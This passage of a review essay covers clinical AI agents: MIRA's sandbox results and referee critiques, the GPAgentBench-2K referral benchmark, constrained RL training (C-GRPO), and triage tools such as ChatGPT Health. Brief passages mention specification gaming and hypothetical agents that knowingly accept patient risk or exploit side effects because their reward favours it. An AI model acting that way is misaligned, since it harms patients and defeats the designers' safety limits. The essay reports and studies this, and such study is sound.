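| RadiologyRequest | Choose from 16 types of imaging and 19 body regions |
| MedicationRequest | Enter any drug and dose, with one of 33 routes |
| ProcedureSearch | Search 85,257 procedure names |
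| ProcedureRequest | Request a procedure that the search has found |
| Plan | Get a list of next steps |
| Admission | Record a diagnosis and close the case |

The appendicitis case above takes about ten calls. If MIRA could pick from 85,000 options at each call, there would be 85,000^10, or about 2 × 10^49, possible sequences. If we count only which of the 11 tools it calls, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion. Counting the contents of every order gives far more than either, because a laboratory order can include any combination of the 246 tests, so a single order can be filled in 2^246, or about 10^74, ways.

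In practice, MIRA chooses among far fewer than 85,000 options at any one step. More than 99 per cent of those options are procedure names, which MIRA finds by searching a catalogue. Each search returns at most ten names, and MIRA requests one of them. It can search again with different words, so it can reach most of the catalogue.

The order of the steps is also largely fixed. MIRA's instructions, which Kather reproduces in the supplement, first tell GPT-4o that it is a medical superintelligence. It must then take the history, run the planned tests, and treat the patient, calling Plan after each step, before it closes the case. GPT-4o has to follow each plan strictly, so o1-preview makes many of the medical choices and GPT-4o carries them out.

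The logs of MIRA's actions match this script. For all eight diagnoses in the study, they start with the history and end with admission, and in between MIRA usually moves from less invasive steps to more invasive ones. If the script and the results so far leave two sensible choices at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences. With three choices, there are 59,049. These counts are rough guesses. The logs show only what MIRA usually does, so a hospital would still have to guard against MIRA placing a strange order at any step.

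In the sandbox, MIRA's actions also have no consequences for the patient. The software returns the first result that the hospital recorded in the first 24 hours, whatever MIRA has done. If MIRA prescribed a drug that damages the kidneys, the next kidney test would be no worse. MIRA can plan a sensible order of tests and treatments, but the study cannot test whether it would notice that a treatment was failing and change it. MIRA also could not learn to exploit a side effect of its own actions the way the machine in Russell's cancer example does.

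MIRA's action space is narrower than those in the thought experiments. Its designers compiled a long list of options, but each is something a hospital doctor might order for the patient in front of them, and none lets MIRA reach anyone else. Because the list stayed almost the same throughout the study, the results cannot show whether more options make an agent less reliable. A separate experiment tests this by varying the number of permitted actions.

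### Results on 574 cases

Ferber and colleagues ran MIRA on 574 cases of appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pancreatitis, pancreatic cancer, pneumonia, urinary tract infection and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). MIRA's diagnosis agreed with the hospital's in 88.9 per cent of cases. They agreed in 146 of the 148 appendicitis cases, but in only 77.6 per cent of the urinary tract infections and 72.4 per cent of the pneumonias. Without the appendicitis cases, which make up a quarter of the total, the overall figure would be about 85 per cent.

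Physicians then worked through 311 of these cases in an interface that imitates hospital software, questioning the same simulated patients with the same tools as MIRA. Four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience divided the cases among themselves and got 78.1 per cent right. MIRA got 87.8 per cent of the same cases right, about 30 more. A second group, of four junior doctors and two specialists, scored 71.1 per cent.

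Part of MIRA's lead may come from ordering more blood tests. It requested 51.1 per cent of the blood tests that the Boston hospital had run, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3 per cent. One referee objected that an agent that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is expensive but not necessarily intelligent. Ferber and colleagues answer that the additional tests were cheap and that the physicians, if anything, ordered slightly more scans. The interface may also have discouraged the physicians from ordering blood tests. It listed each test as a separate checkbox, without the ready-made panels that doctors normally order, and ticking dozens of boxes is tedious for a person but trivial for a language model.

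Choosing procedures was harder for MIRA. It requested 53.5 per cent of the procedures that patients had, compared with 38.3 per cent for the board-certified physicians. It requested all 124 of the keyhole appendix removals on record for appendicitis, but only 15 of the 55 procedures for pancreatitis. Some procedures became necessary only later in the hospital stay, so nobody could have identified them all from the first day's data.

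Ferber and colleagues also compared drug orders with treatment guidelines. On average, 81 per cent of MIRA's choices for a patient followed the guidelines, against 46 per cent for the board-certified physicians. The appendicitis cases make this gap less convincing. MIRA's antibiotics met the guideline in 55 per cent of these cases and the physicians' in 13 per cent, but experienced doctors know that patients need antibiotics before an appendix operation, so the 13 per cent probably reflects the artificial task more than their ordinary practice. MIRA also had help from the instructions for its planning model, which contain a sample prescription for ceftriaxone and metronidazole, a combination that the appendicitis guideline recommends, though at higher doses. For an inflamed gallbladder, the physicians chose antibiotics slightly better than MIRA did, but the difference could have been due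 to chance.

### Prescriptions and admissions

A board-certified physician checked the safety of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients. The physician found no severe drug interactions, drugs the patient was allergic to, doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys, or dangerous use of opioids or drugs that disturb the heart rhythm, but did find three cases of duplication. MIRA ordered an anti-nausea drug twice for one patient. For another, it correctly started two blood thinners together but did not note when to stop one. For a third, who had diabetes and a dangerously high potassium level, it ordered an extra dose of insulin to lower the potassium but did not explain this clearly enough in the order.

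A separate check covered the individual fields in 468 prescriptions. The written instructions were wrong in only one, but the structured fields had the wrong dose number in 11 and the wrong route in 15. In a live record, a nurse who read the text would give the drug correctly, but a pump or pharmacy system that read only the structured fields might not.

The sample is small for a system that might treat thousands of people. If one patient in 20 received a severely unsafe prescription, a sample of 56 would still have about a 6 per cent chance of including none of them. A referee also complained that the safety check was too small.

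The hospital had admitted all 574 patients, and in the main experiment MIRA could close a case only by admitting the patient. Two referees therefore asked how it would handle patients who could safely go home. Ferber and colleagues built 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism from 20 real ones and gave MIRA a tool for discharging patients. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed by the usual clinical scores, and 9 of the 42 who did not. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer for that patient than wrongly sending them home, but the stay has its own risks and takes up a bed.

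Another experiment altered the simulated patients. Some were very anxious, some insisted that they were healthy or had cancer, some spoke only German or French, and some had their sex changed. Each change applied to 80 cases, on which MIRA normally scored 94 per cent. Accuracy fell under all six changes, by 1 to 10 percentage points, with the largest drop when the patient's sex was changed. None of the drops was statistically significant after a correction for running six tests, and Ferber and colleagues conclude that MIRA's performance was stable. That conclusion is too generous, because 80 cases are too few to rule out a 10-point drop, which would matter in an emergency department.

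### The referees' objections

Nature published the referees' reports on Kather's *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* with the replies. The first manuscript called the system AIDOC, a name the team later changed because a radiology company already had it. The manuscript also described the system as fully autonomous and claimed that it significantly outperformed human physicians. One referee wrote that the evidence supported neither claim.

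Kather agreed to tone down the wording. The published paper still calls MIRA an autonomous agent, but it says the results come from a sandbox and recommends that agents assist doctors rather than replace them. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrow tasks, such as listing the medicines a patient takes, with a physician checking the work. MIRA completed whole cases without anyone approving its steps, but approval was unnecessary because no patient could be harmed. Its autonomy in the sandbox is therefore poor evidence that a hospital could safely allow the same.

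The comparison with physicians drew the most criticism. It first included only six physicians, one of them a radiologist and another who had just passed the licensing examination. A referee asked for board-certified emergency physicians. Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine, so the team recruited four board-certified physicians with emergency experience and repeated the comparison. MIRA still performed better, but by a smaller margin. The referee also wanted the physicians to rate how realistic the simulation was. Kather declined, saying they might no longer remember it accurately.

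Another referee, a surgeon, objected more fundamentally that the task suited a language model better than a person, because a doctor's work involves much more than filling in an electronic record. Using more experienced physicians does not solve that problem, because they still could not see or touch a patient and had to use an unfamiliar interface. The surgeon saw more promise in parts of the system, such as ordering drugs and laboratory tests, and also thought that confining a language model to a fixed set of actions probably made it safer, because it had less room to invent things.

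The scores for listing home medicines depended partly on the marking. In the first manuscript, MIRA recorded 94.6 per cent of them and the physicians about 5 per cent. But MIRA had instructions to enter every drug, while the doctors often wrote "continue home medications", as they would at work, and got no credit. Once that phrase counted as a full list, the board-certified physicians reached 12.5 per cent. Kather now attributes the remaining gap to how emergency departments divide up work, since other staff often complete the list later, and does not treat it as proof that the agent is clinically better.

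The referees were also concerned about how the team had selected the cases. Two physicians had read 600 of them and removed 26. Kather replied that the 26 lacked essential information, such as a chest X-ray that another hospital had kept, and that nobody had removed a case for being difficult. At a referee's request, another physician checked 90 of the remaining diagnoses and agreed with all of them.

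An earlier selection step probably did more to make the cases easy. The team kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their diagnosis at discharge. If the hospital had at first mistaken a clot in the lung for pneumonia, for example, the case would not be in the test. This rule was reasonable because a wrong first diagnosis may mean that the necessary data did not exist yet. But a second opinion would be most useful for the patients it excluded. The results therefore apply only to eight diseases, and only to cases that the hospital diagnosed correctly at the start.

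The simulated patients may also have been easy to interview. Their answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know how the case ended. One referee called such a patient a perfect historian, who describes symptoms more clearly and logically than a frightened person in pain would. In response, the team checked all 933 conversations that MIRA and the physicians had held and tried to trick the simulated patients with 880 hostile prompts. No simulated patient gave away the diagnosis in either test, but a patient can give an unusually clear account without naming the disease. The referee accepted the additional work and noted that only a trial with real patients could settle the matter.

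If MIRA ordered a test that the Boston doctors had not, the software returned a message that no result was available. A referee found this unrealistic and suggested that a clinician stand in for the record, with delays and made-up results. Kather replied that inventing results is risky, because they would have to fit the patient's other diseases and as many as 26 drugs at once. A missing result also resembles what happens when a machine breaks down.

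Missing results can also be clues, as they were in the early trials of MAI-DxO. In MIRA's sandbox, a result exists only if a real doctor thought the test worth ordering, so whether a result exists is a small clue. The physicians had the same clues, so this probably does not explain MIRA's lead, but it may have raised all the scores.

Language models also graded much of the work. One referee warned that graders built on GPT-4o might favour an agent running on GPT-4o because its style was familiar. The team had a physician regrade a sample without knowing whose answers they were. The physician and the model agreed on 96.5 per cent of 200 diagnoses. The model misgraded about 4.8 per cent of MIRA's answers and 2.1 per cent of the physicians'. Even if all these errors had favoured MIRA, they would explain only about 7 points of its nearly 10-point lead. The physician and the model agreed on every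 procedure, but there were only 17 comparisons, so the diagnosis scores are more trustworthy.

The cases might also have been in GPT-4o's training data. MIMIC-IV is open to any researcher who registers and completes a course, and OpenAI does not disclose what the model was trained on. Ferber and colleagues think an overlap is unlikely but cannot exclude it, and they acknowledge in the published paper that the results may be an upper bound.

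### Longer tasks

Agents do worse when they have to get every part of a case right, not just the diagnosis. MedAgentBench, an early benchmark from 2025, tested agents in a virtual health record. The best agent completed 46 per cent of the 100 tasks in the newer PhysicianBench, which take about 27 tool calls each.

An agent can do almost every step of a task that long correctly and still fail more than half its tasks. If all 27 calls have to succeed and each has the same independent chance of success, a 46 per cent completion rate implies that about 97.2 per cent of individual calls succeed. To complete 90 per cent of the tasks, an agent would need about 99.6 per cent of calls to succeed, which means making roughly one-seventh as many errors. Real errors are not independent. An agent may notice a failed search and try again, or misread a patient's age at the start and get everything after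 it wrong.

The evidence for the assumption of great capability is therefore mixed. MIRA's diagnoses suggest that a language model from 2024 already had much of the necessary medical knowledge. PhysicianBench suggests that carrying out a long series of actions without a serious mistake is harder, and the plans in the cancer stories would take far more than 27 steps. This limit may not last, because better models could quickly reduce the error rate per step.

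An unreliable agent can still do harm, because it may place 20 orders before it fails a task, some of them for the wrong drug or the wrong patient. A completion rate counts all failures equally, so an agent that leaves out a follow-up appointment scores the same as one that orders ten times the correct dose.

### Agents in live records

Agents that work with real patients' records have much less freedom than MIRA. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, have built an assistant that makes suggestions to clinicians in primary care. Ferber and colleagues describe it as a non-autonomous safety net. A clinician sees the patient, decides on the treatment and can ignore the advice. If the assistant suggests the wrong antibiotic, the clinician has to agree before the patient gets it, whereas in its sandbox MIRA enters orders straight into the record.

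The assistants from Epic and Oracle, which supply the record software for most American hospitals, also began by writing drafts for clinicians to edit and approve. Epic's assistant drafts replies to patients' messages, and Oracle's drafts consultation notes from recordings. Neither task involves placing orders, though a false statement in a note can still do harm because the next doctor may rely on it.

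In the supplement, Kather proposes a similar arrangement for MIRA. Every order would stay pending until a physician had reviewed it, edited it if necessary and approved it with a click. This would need little new technology, because FHIR requests already have a status field with values such as "draft" and "active". Whether the agent advises or acts depends on who has permission to activate a request. A hospital could remove prior review by changing that permission, without making the agent any more capable.

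The review's protection depends on how carefully the physician reads. In one example from the supplement, MIRA entered 31 medicines for a single patient, most with a dose, a frequency and a route. MIRA saves little time if the physician checks every field against the patient's own account, but a physician who approves the whole list at a glance may miss a wrong dose.

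## What happens when the set of permitted actions grows

MIRA's 85,000 options hardly changed during its tests, but *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) widened the set of permitted actions from two to six. It had 16 language models play the general practitioner (GP) in a simulated practice built from the records of real GP visits.

GPs must recognise which patients need a specialist or a hospital, so the benchmark contains both patients whom a GP could safely treat and patients who needed a referral. Two senior physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, checked the records and kept the 2,428 cases that both approved. The main test uses 485 of these cases, 284 for local treatment and 201 for referral.

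### Six actions and a rule about their order

The agent can ask the patient a question, examine the patient, order a test, name a diagnosis, treat, or refer. It takes one action per turn and has ten turns. Treating or referring ends the consultation.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the patient using the record and a persona that sets the patient's personality, language skills, memory and degree of confusion. A confused patient with a poor memory may leave out something important unless the agent asks directly. The two physicians read 32 complete conversations and judged 97 per cent of the patient's turns consistent with the record and 94 per cent realistic. Examination and test results come straight from the record. If the agent requests a result that isn't there, the software replies that it is unavailable.

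The software also limits which actions the agent can take at each stage. While collecting evidence, the agent can ask, examine, test, diagnose or refer. Once it has named a diagnosis, it can only treat. Every completed consultation therefore consists of some mix of questions, examinations and tests, followed by either a referral or a diagnosis and treatment. Counting only the type of action, 39,365 such sequences finish within ten turns, compared with 6^10, or about 60 million, sequences if the agent could choose any of the six actions at every turn.

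This rule departs from ordinary practice, where a GP often refers a patient because of a diagnosis. In one case, a patient had blood in the stool and an irregular mass in the rectum. The model Qwen2.5 ordered another test, diagnosed rectal cancer and treated it locally, which Chen and colleagues count as unsafe. Once it had made the diagnosis, though, it could no longer refer the patient. The instructions explain the rule in advance, so the model should have referred earlier, but some of the missed referrals in the benchmark may come from the rule rather than from poor medical judgement. The safety score also depends only on the final action, so a treatment plan that told the patient to see a surgeon would apparently still count as a missed referral.

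### From two actions to six

When only two actions were permitted, the agent read everything about the patient, then diagnosed and treated. Chen and colleagues added the other four actions in stages and kept the cases and personas the same. When an action was unavailable, they gave the agent the information that action would have provided. For example, an agent that could not order tests saw the test results in the opening description.

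Diagnostic accuracy fell at every stage for every model shown, by up to 21 percentage points in total. Adding questions lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on average, and adding tests lowered it by 7.0. The treatment score fell most, by 2.9 points on average, when the agents gained the option to refer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger action space, since the agent had access to the same information in every setting. But ten turns may not be enough to get all of it. An average record contains about four examinations and three tests. If each takes one turn, and the diagnosis and treatment take two more, only one turn remains for questions. The simulated patients also forget things. An agent with six actions may therefore have based its decisions on less information than an agent with two.

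The longer horizon seems to explain the difficulty better than the number of tests does. With two actions, the agent takes two steps in a fixed order, but with six it has to decide what to find out and when it has enough information to stop. Diagnostic dialogue systems face the same stopping problem. The number of tests is probably not the main difficulty, because the agent's instructions list only those available for the patient at hand, usually about three of the 584 in the records.

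Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, ran a smaller experiment in which a model from the Qwen family started from the same evidence under two sets of options. They took 50 synthetic patients and revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the information about each, which gave 200 situations. Under the first set, the model could diagnose or abstain. Under the second, it could diagnose, ask for one more piece of information, or hand the patient to a clinician.

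With two options, the model made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With three, it made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones, avoiding 14 of the original 32 errors but making at least 12 new ones. It was also bad at judging when to ask, requesting more information in half of the situations where it already had all of it. It reached a correct diagnosis 44 per cent of the time when it picked the question and 38 per cent when the researchers picked one at random, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison covers only one model and invented patients, but it suggests that another option helps only if the agent can tell when to use it.

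Training on a few actions may also transfer badly to a larger set. Other researchers had trained the agent DoctorAgent-RL only to ask questions and diagnose. Given all six actions, it diagnosed 41.0 per cent of cases correctly, barely more than the model it was based on, and spent over a third of its turns repeating questions.

In the cancer stories, having more permitted actions makes the machine more dangerous because it can find more effective plans. In these two experiments, the main effect of giving the agents more options was that they made more mistakes.

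### Missed referrals and unnecessary ones

With all six actions available, the models that diagnosed best often failed to refer patients who needed a referral. The table shows missed referrals as a share of the 201 patients who needed one, and unnecessary referrals as a share of the 284 who did not.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
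| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Huatuo-o1 (72B) | 62.3% | 39.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.4 graded the diagnoses, including its own, but when Claude Opus 4.7 checked three of the scores as a second grader, each changed by less than one point. The referral figures depend only on the final action, so no grader was necessary for them.

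Claude Opus 4.7 missed 135 of the 201 necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 81, but it referred 204 of the 284 patients who didn't need a specialist. Chen and colleagues therefore describe some models as overconfident and others as overcautious.

The models seem to have had trouble telling the two groups of patients apart, as well as a problem with caution. Claude Opus 4.7 referred 33 per cent of the patients who needed it and 28 per cent of those who did not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49 and 38 per cent. A developer could adjust a model's caution by telling it to refer more or less often, but that alone would probably not help it identify which patients need a referral.

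An agent that treated every patient locally would choose the right final action in 58.6 per cent of cases, which is better than every tested model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 60.2 per cent. An agent that referred every patient would miss no necessary referrals but would make 284 unnecessary ones. If a missed referral is twice as bad as an unnecessary one, the agent that refers everyone beats every tested model, although it would be useless as a GP and would overwhelm the specialists.

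The labels may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions about whom to refer reflect the habits of particular institutions. A language model has to guess the habits that a doctor learns by working in a clinic. The rates would probably differ in another health system, and would probably be better if the instructions included the local referral criteria.

Larger models were better at diagnosis but not clearly better at deciding whom to refer. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, correct diagnoses rose from 40.4 to 54.1 per cent. Missed referrals fell from 89.6 to 54.7 per cent, but unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1 to 52.8 per cent, so the larger model mainly referred more people, whether or not they needed it.

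Chen and colleagues tested these models without training them on the benchmark's score and told them to put safety first. The missed referrals are therefore most likely errors of judgement, and an agent with better judgement would make fewer of them. The machines in the thought experiments, by contrast, can judge a risk correctly and take it anyway because the objective rewards it, as in the specification gaming that researchers have observed in general-purpose models.

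### When the unsafe choice scores higher

Suppose an agent gets 0.7 points for treating a patient locally and none for referring them. There is a 20 per cent risk that the patient needed a referral, and the designers subtract a penalty, λ, for each necessary referral the agent misses. Local treatment then scores 0.7 − 0.2λ on average, which is above zero when λ is below 3.5. With a penalty of 3, the average is 0.1, so an agent that knows the risk exactly will still treat the patient, and better medical knowledge would not change its choice.

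A penalty of 4 would make the agent refer this patient, but the break-even penalty depends on the reward and the risk. It is 7 for a patient with a 10 per cent risk. The designers would have to find one penalty that gives acceptable results across all patients, usually by trial and error.

The alternative is to set a limit on harm separately from the reward. Chen and colleagues state the GP's task this way, as a constrained Markov decision process:

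maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ ε_k for every k

Here π is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J_R(π) is the average total reward it earns per consultation. Later rewards count in full, so the discount factor γ from the usual formula is 1. C_k is the cost of type k, and the benchmark has two types, unsafe final actions and money spent on tests. J_Ck(π) is the average total of that cost per consultation, and ε_k is the most the designers will accept. A policy that exceeds either limit is ruled out, however much reward it earns.

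In the example, suppose the designers limit the average risk of a missed referral to 0.05. If every patient has a risk of 0.2, the agent can treat at most a quarter of them, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. It has to refer the rest, and its average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.175.

Since the patients are identical, the agent would have to choose at random whom to treat. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that the best policy under a limit may have to randomise, and that it is hard to explain random decisions or hold anyone accountable for them. For example, a clinic would struggle to justify to a patient with a missed cancer a random choice that kept them from a specialist.

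No fixed penalty produces this policy. With a penalty below 3.5 the agent treats everyone, and above 3.5 it refers everyone. At exactly 3.5 every mixture scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer a quarter. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two places, and no fixed weighting of the rewards could guarantee this. Their solution keeps adjusting the weights while the agent works, so that the reward for visiting a neglected place rises.

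A limit on the average still permits a lot of harm. At 0.05, an agent that treats 1,000 patients may miss 50 referrals, and a missed cancer counts the same as a missed appointment about a sore knee. The limit also allows high risks for some patients if the risks for others are low. Suppose 90 of 100 patients have a risk of 1 per cent and the other ten have a risk of 40 per cent. The average is 4.9 per cent, which is within the limit. Because each treatment earns 0.7 points, the policy with the highest reward treats all 100 patients locally.

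*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model's two responses have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is below zero, so the model meets the limit even though one response is unsafe. The paper's method penalises each unsafe response separately, so safe ones cannot offset it. A similar rule for the 100 patients might cap each patient's risk at 5 per cent. The agent would then refer the ten high-risk patients and give up 7 of its 70 points.

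Neither kind of limit prevents unnecessary referrals. An agent that refers every patient never misses a referral, so it meets any limit on missed referrals. Therefore, only the reward for treating patients gives it a reason to do anything else.

### Training under a limit

Chen and colleagues also tried to train a better agent, starting with the smallest Qwen2.5 model and comparing two training methods. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same case several times. The method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes above-average attempts more likely. Each score combines all rewards and penalties.

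Constrained GRPO, or C-GRPO, comes from Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, who tested it on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. It standardises the reward and each cost separately before combining them. It also adjusts the penalty after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − ε))

Ĉ is the cost measured in the latest round, ε is the limit, and η sets how fast the penalty changes. If a failed consultation has a cost of 1 and any other has a cost of 0, the average cost is the failure rate. With a limit of 0.05 and a measured rate of 0.20, the penalty rises by 0.15η. Once the rate drops below 0.05, the penalty falls and the reward has more influence on training again.

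Chen and colleagues set the safety limit at 0 rather than at a rate such as 0.05. The measured cost can't be less than 0, so the safety penalty could never fall. They capped it at 6 to keep training stable. If the penalty reaches the cap, it stays there, and the method then works like training with a fixed safety penalty.

Another weakness of the safety cost is that it equals 1 for any wrong final action, so an unnecessary referral counts as much as a missed one, although Chen and colleagues regard missed referrals as the more serious error. Image classifiers that weight all mistakes equally have the same flaw.

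The rewards also favour local treatment. A correct diagnosis earns 5 points and a good treatment plan up to 3, but an agent that refers the patient earns neither because it never names a diagnosis. Suppose an agent can expect 4.2 points from treating a patient, and a single score subtracts 6 for a wrong referral or a missed one. The agent would then score best by treating unless the chance that the patient needs a referral exceeds 85 per cent, or 63 per cent if treatment earns points only when it was the right choice. C-GRPO rescales the rewards and costs, so these thresholds do not apply to it directly. But a developer who just added up the points would get an agent that referred patients far too late.

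The results for the small model were:

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO, single score | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| C-GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

C-GRPO reduced missed referrals from 180 to 165 out of 201, and single-score training reduced them to 168. The three-patient difference could easily be chance. C-GRPO's 3.7-point lead in diagnosis is also small, given a standard error of 3.2 points for the untrained model alone. The trained agent did refer the patient with the rectal mass, but it still missed more than four in five needed referrals, and Chen and colleagues call its safety far from clinically acceptable.

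They argue that a single score teaches an agent to accept safety violations when the reward is large enough. The arithmetic above supports this, but their experiment does not demonstrate it, because single-score training reduced missed referrals. Better evidence comes from robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that agents trained without limits in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, earned high rewards but exceeded the safety limits. *SafeDojo* (2026) explains that when designers subtract a penalty from a robot's reward, an action that breaks the limit can still score highest, as in the 0.7 example for patients. Whether medical training would have this effect remains to be tested.

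One likely reason for C-GRPO's small gains is that the model hardly ever referred patients before training. The method learns by comparing attempts at the same case. If every attempt ends in local treatment, all have the same safety cost, so comparing them provides no information about referral. If a model referred one time in ten, a group of eight attempts would contain no referral about 43 per cent of the time.

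A rising penalty can also fail to change behaviour because of how training standardises scores. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trained models that read text and images to refuse harmful requests. The penalty rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 but had no effect on the model. Harmful responses occurred in 10.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 per cent under ordinary GRPO. The training standardised the score after adding the penalty. If the attempts in a group differ only in harm, a larger penalty increases the differences between their scores and the standard deviation by the same factor, so standardising cancels the increase.

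C-GRPO avoids this cancellation because it applies the penalty after standardising. It still needs examples of correct referrals to learn from. A model like GPT-5.4, which already refers about half of the patients who need it, would supply many more of these than the small Qwen model, the only one Chen and colleagues trained. Their results may therefore understate what the method could do with a stronger model.

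## How triage assistants decide where a patient should go

The simulated GPs in GPAgentBench-2K often misjudged which patients needed a specialist. Where to send a patient is almost the only decision a triage assistant makes. It reads a person's description of their symptoms, asks follow-up questions and assigns one of a few urgency levels, which typically range from staying at home to calling an ambulance. It can under-triage patients, rating them as less urgent than they are, or over-triage them, rating them as more urgent.

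### From free text to five levels

Infermedica runs a free website, Symptomate, where visitors can check their symptoms with a questionnaire or a chatbot. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers compared 100,533 completed questionnaires with 16,357 completed chatbot conversations.

Suppose a man types that his chest feels tight on the stairs and he gets out of breath. A language model picks out the symptoms, matches them to standard medical terms and passes these to a separate program with information on more than 900 diseases, 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors. The program estimates how likely each disease is and selects the follow-up question that should be most informative. The chatbot asks it in ordinary language, and the man's answer goes through the same steps. At the end, the program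 recommends self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a trip to the emergency room or an ambulance.

The chatbot conversations lasted a median of just over eight minutes and collected a median of 36 symptoms and risk factors. The man can type whatever he likes, but the program has only five recommendations to choose from. If each of 36 items could be present or absent, the program would be sorting 2^36, or about 69 billion, possible combinations into those five groups.

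Free text also introduces errors that a questionnaire avoids. In an internal check of 2,500 messages, Infermedica found that 73 per cent of the medical terms the language model extracted were correct. Even so, the company reports that the chatbot did as well as the questionnaire on 120 test cases. A plain chatbot has no separate program to choose the questions and the urgency level, so the language model has to do that too.

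### Who acts on the recommendation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Like Symptomate, it gives advice directly to the public. No clinician checks the advice first, so a person in danger may read that they can wait until tomorrow.

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American virtual clinic, a physician decides where the patient should go. K Health's software first asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes and reads their health record. It shows the patient some initial information about possible conditions, then suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals to the physician, who sees the patient by video. If the software calculates an intermediate probability that the patient needs the emergency department, it suggests only that the physician consider sending them there. K Health built the software from specialised models instead of a general-purpose language model,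 so it is not a clinical agent in the sense used here. AMIE, which had a similar role at Beth Israel, does run on a language model.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to the clinic from the summer of 2024. Physicians who reviewed the cases rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1 per cent of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1 per cent. They rated 2.8 per cent of the software's recommendations potentially harmful, against 4.6 per cent of the treating physicians' decisions. Failing to send a seemingly urgent case to the emergency department, for example, counted as potentially harmful.

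The comparison probably overstates the software's performance. K Health funded the study, its employees helped rate the cases, and the raters knew which recommendations came from the software. The study also left out 133 visits in which the software had withheld its advice, and urgency was hardest to judge in those visits. The reviewers found that the physicians adapted better when new information came up during the visit.

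Reviewing output in advance also takes staff time. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* argues that emergency physicians cannot reasonably read everything patient-facing AI systems produce, and recommends that nurses or quality coordinators take over part of the review.

A triage system could also book the appointment or put the patient in a queue by itself. The simulated GPs' referrals took effect as soon as the model chose them. Symptomate and the software at Cedars-Sinai Connect leave that step to the patient or the physician. Automatic booking would remove a safeguard, because a worried patient can ignore advice to wait but cannot easily get around a system that offers no earlier appointment.

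### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which researchers sent 960 messages to ChatGPT Health over three days in January 2026, when it ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a misleading remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels, and three physicians had decided the right answers in advance.

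For half the cases, only one level was correct. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) gives the errors in both directions:

| Correct level | Under-triage | Correct | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
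| Go to the emergency department now | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

The last row attracted the most attention, but it covers only two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency messages, 28 of them about asthma. In one explanation, it mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

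Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 messages about these illnesses. Across all six illnesses, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 messages, or 17 per cent. The researchers suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop.

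The misleading remarks had an effect only in cases where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable. They raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent, and nearly all of those recommendations were still acceptable.

A more worrying failure involved the banner that links to a suicide helpline. One patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of his message that described only his symptoms, but for none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, even though normal results do not make a person with suicidal thoughts any safer.

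### How the answer format changes the result

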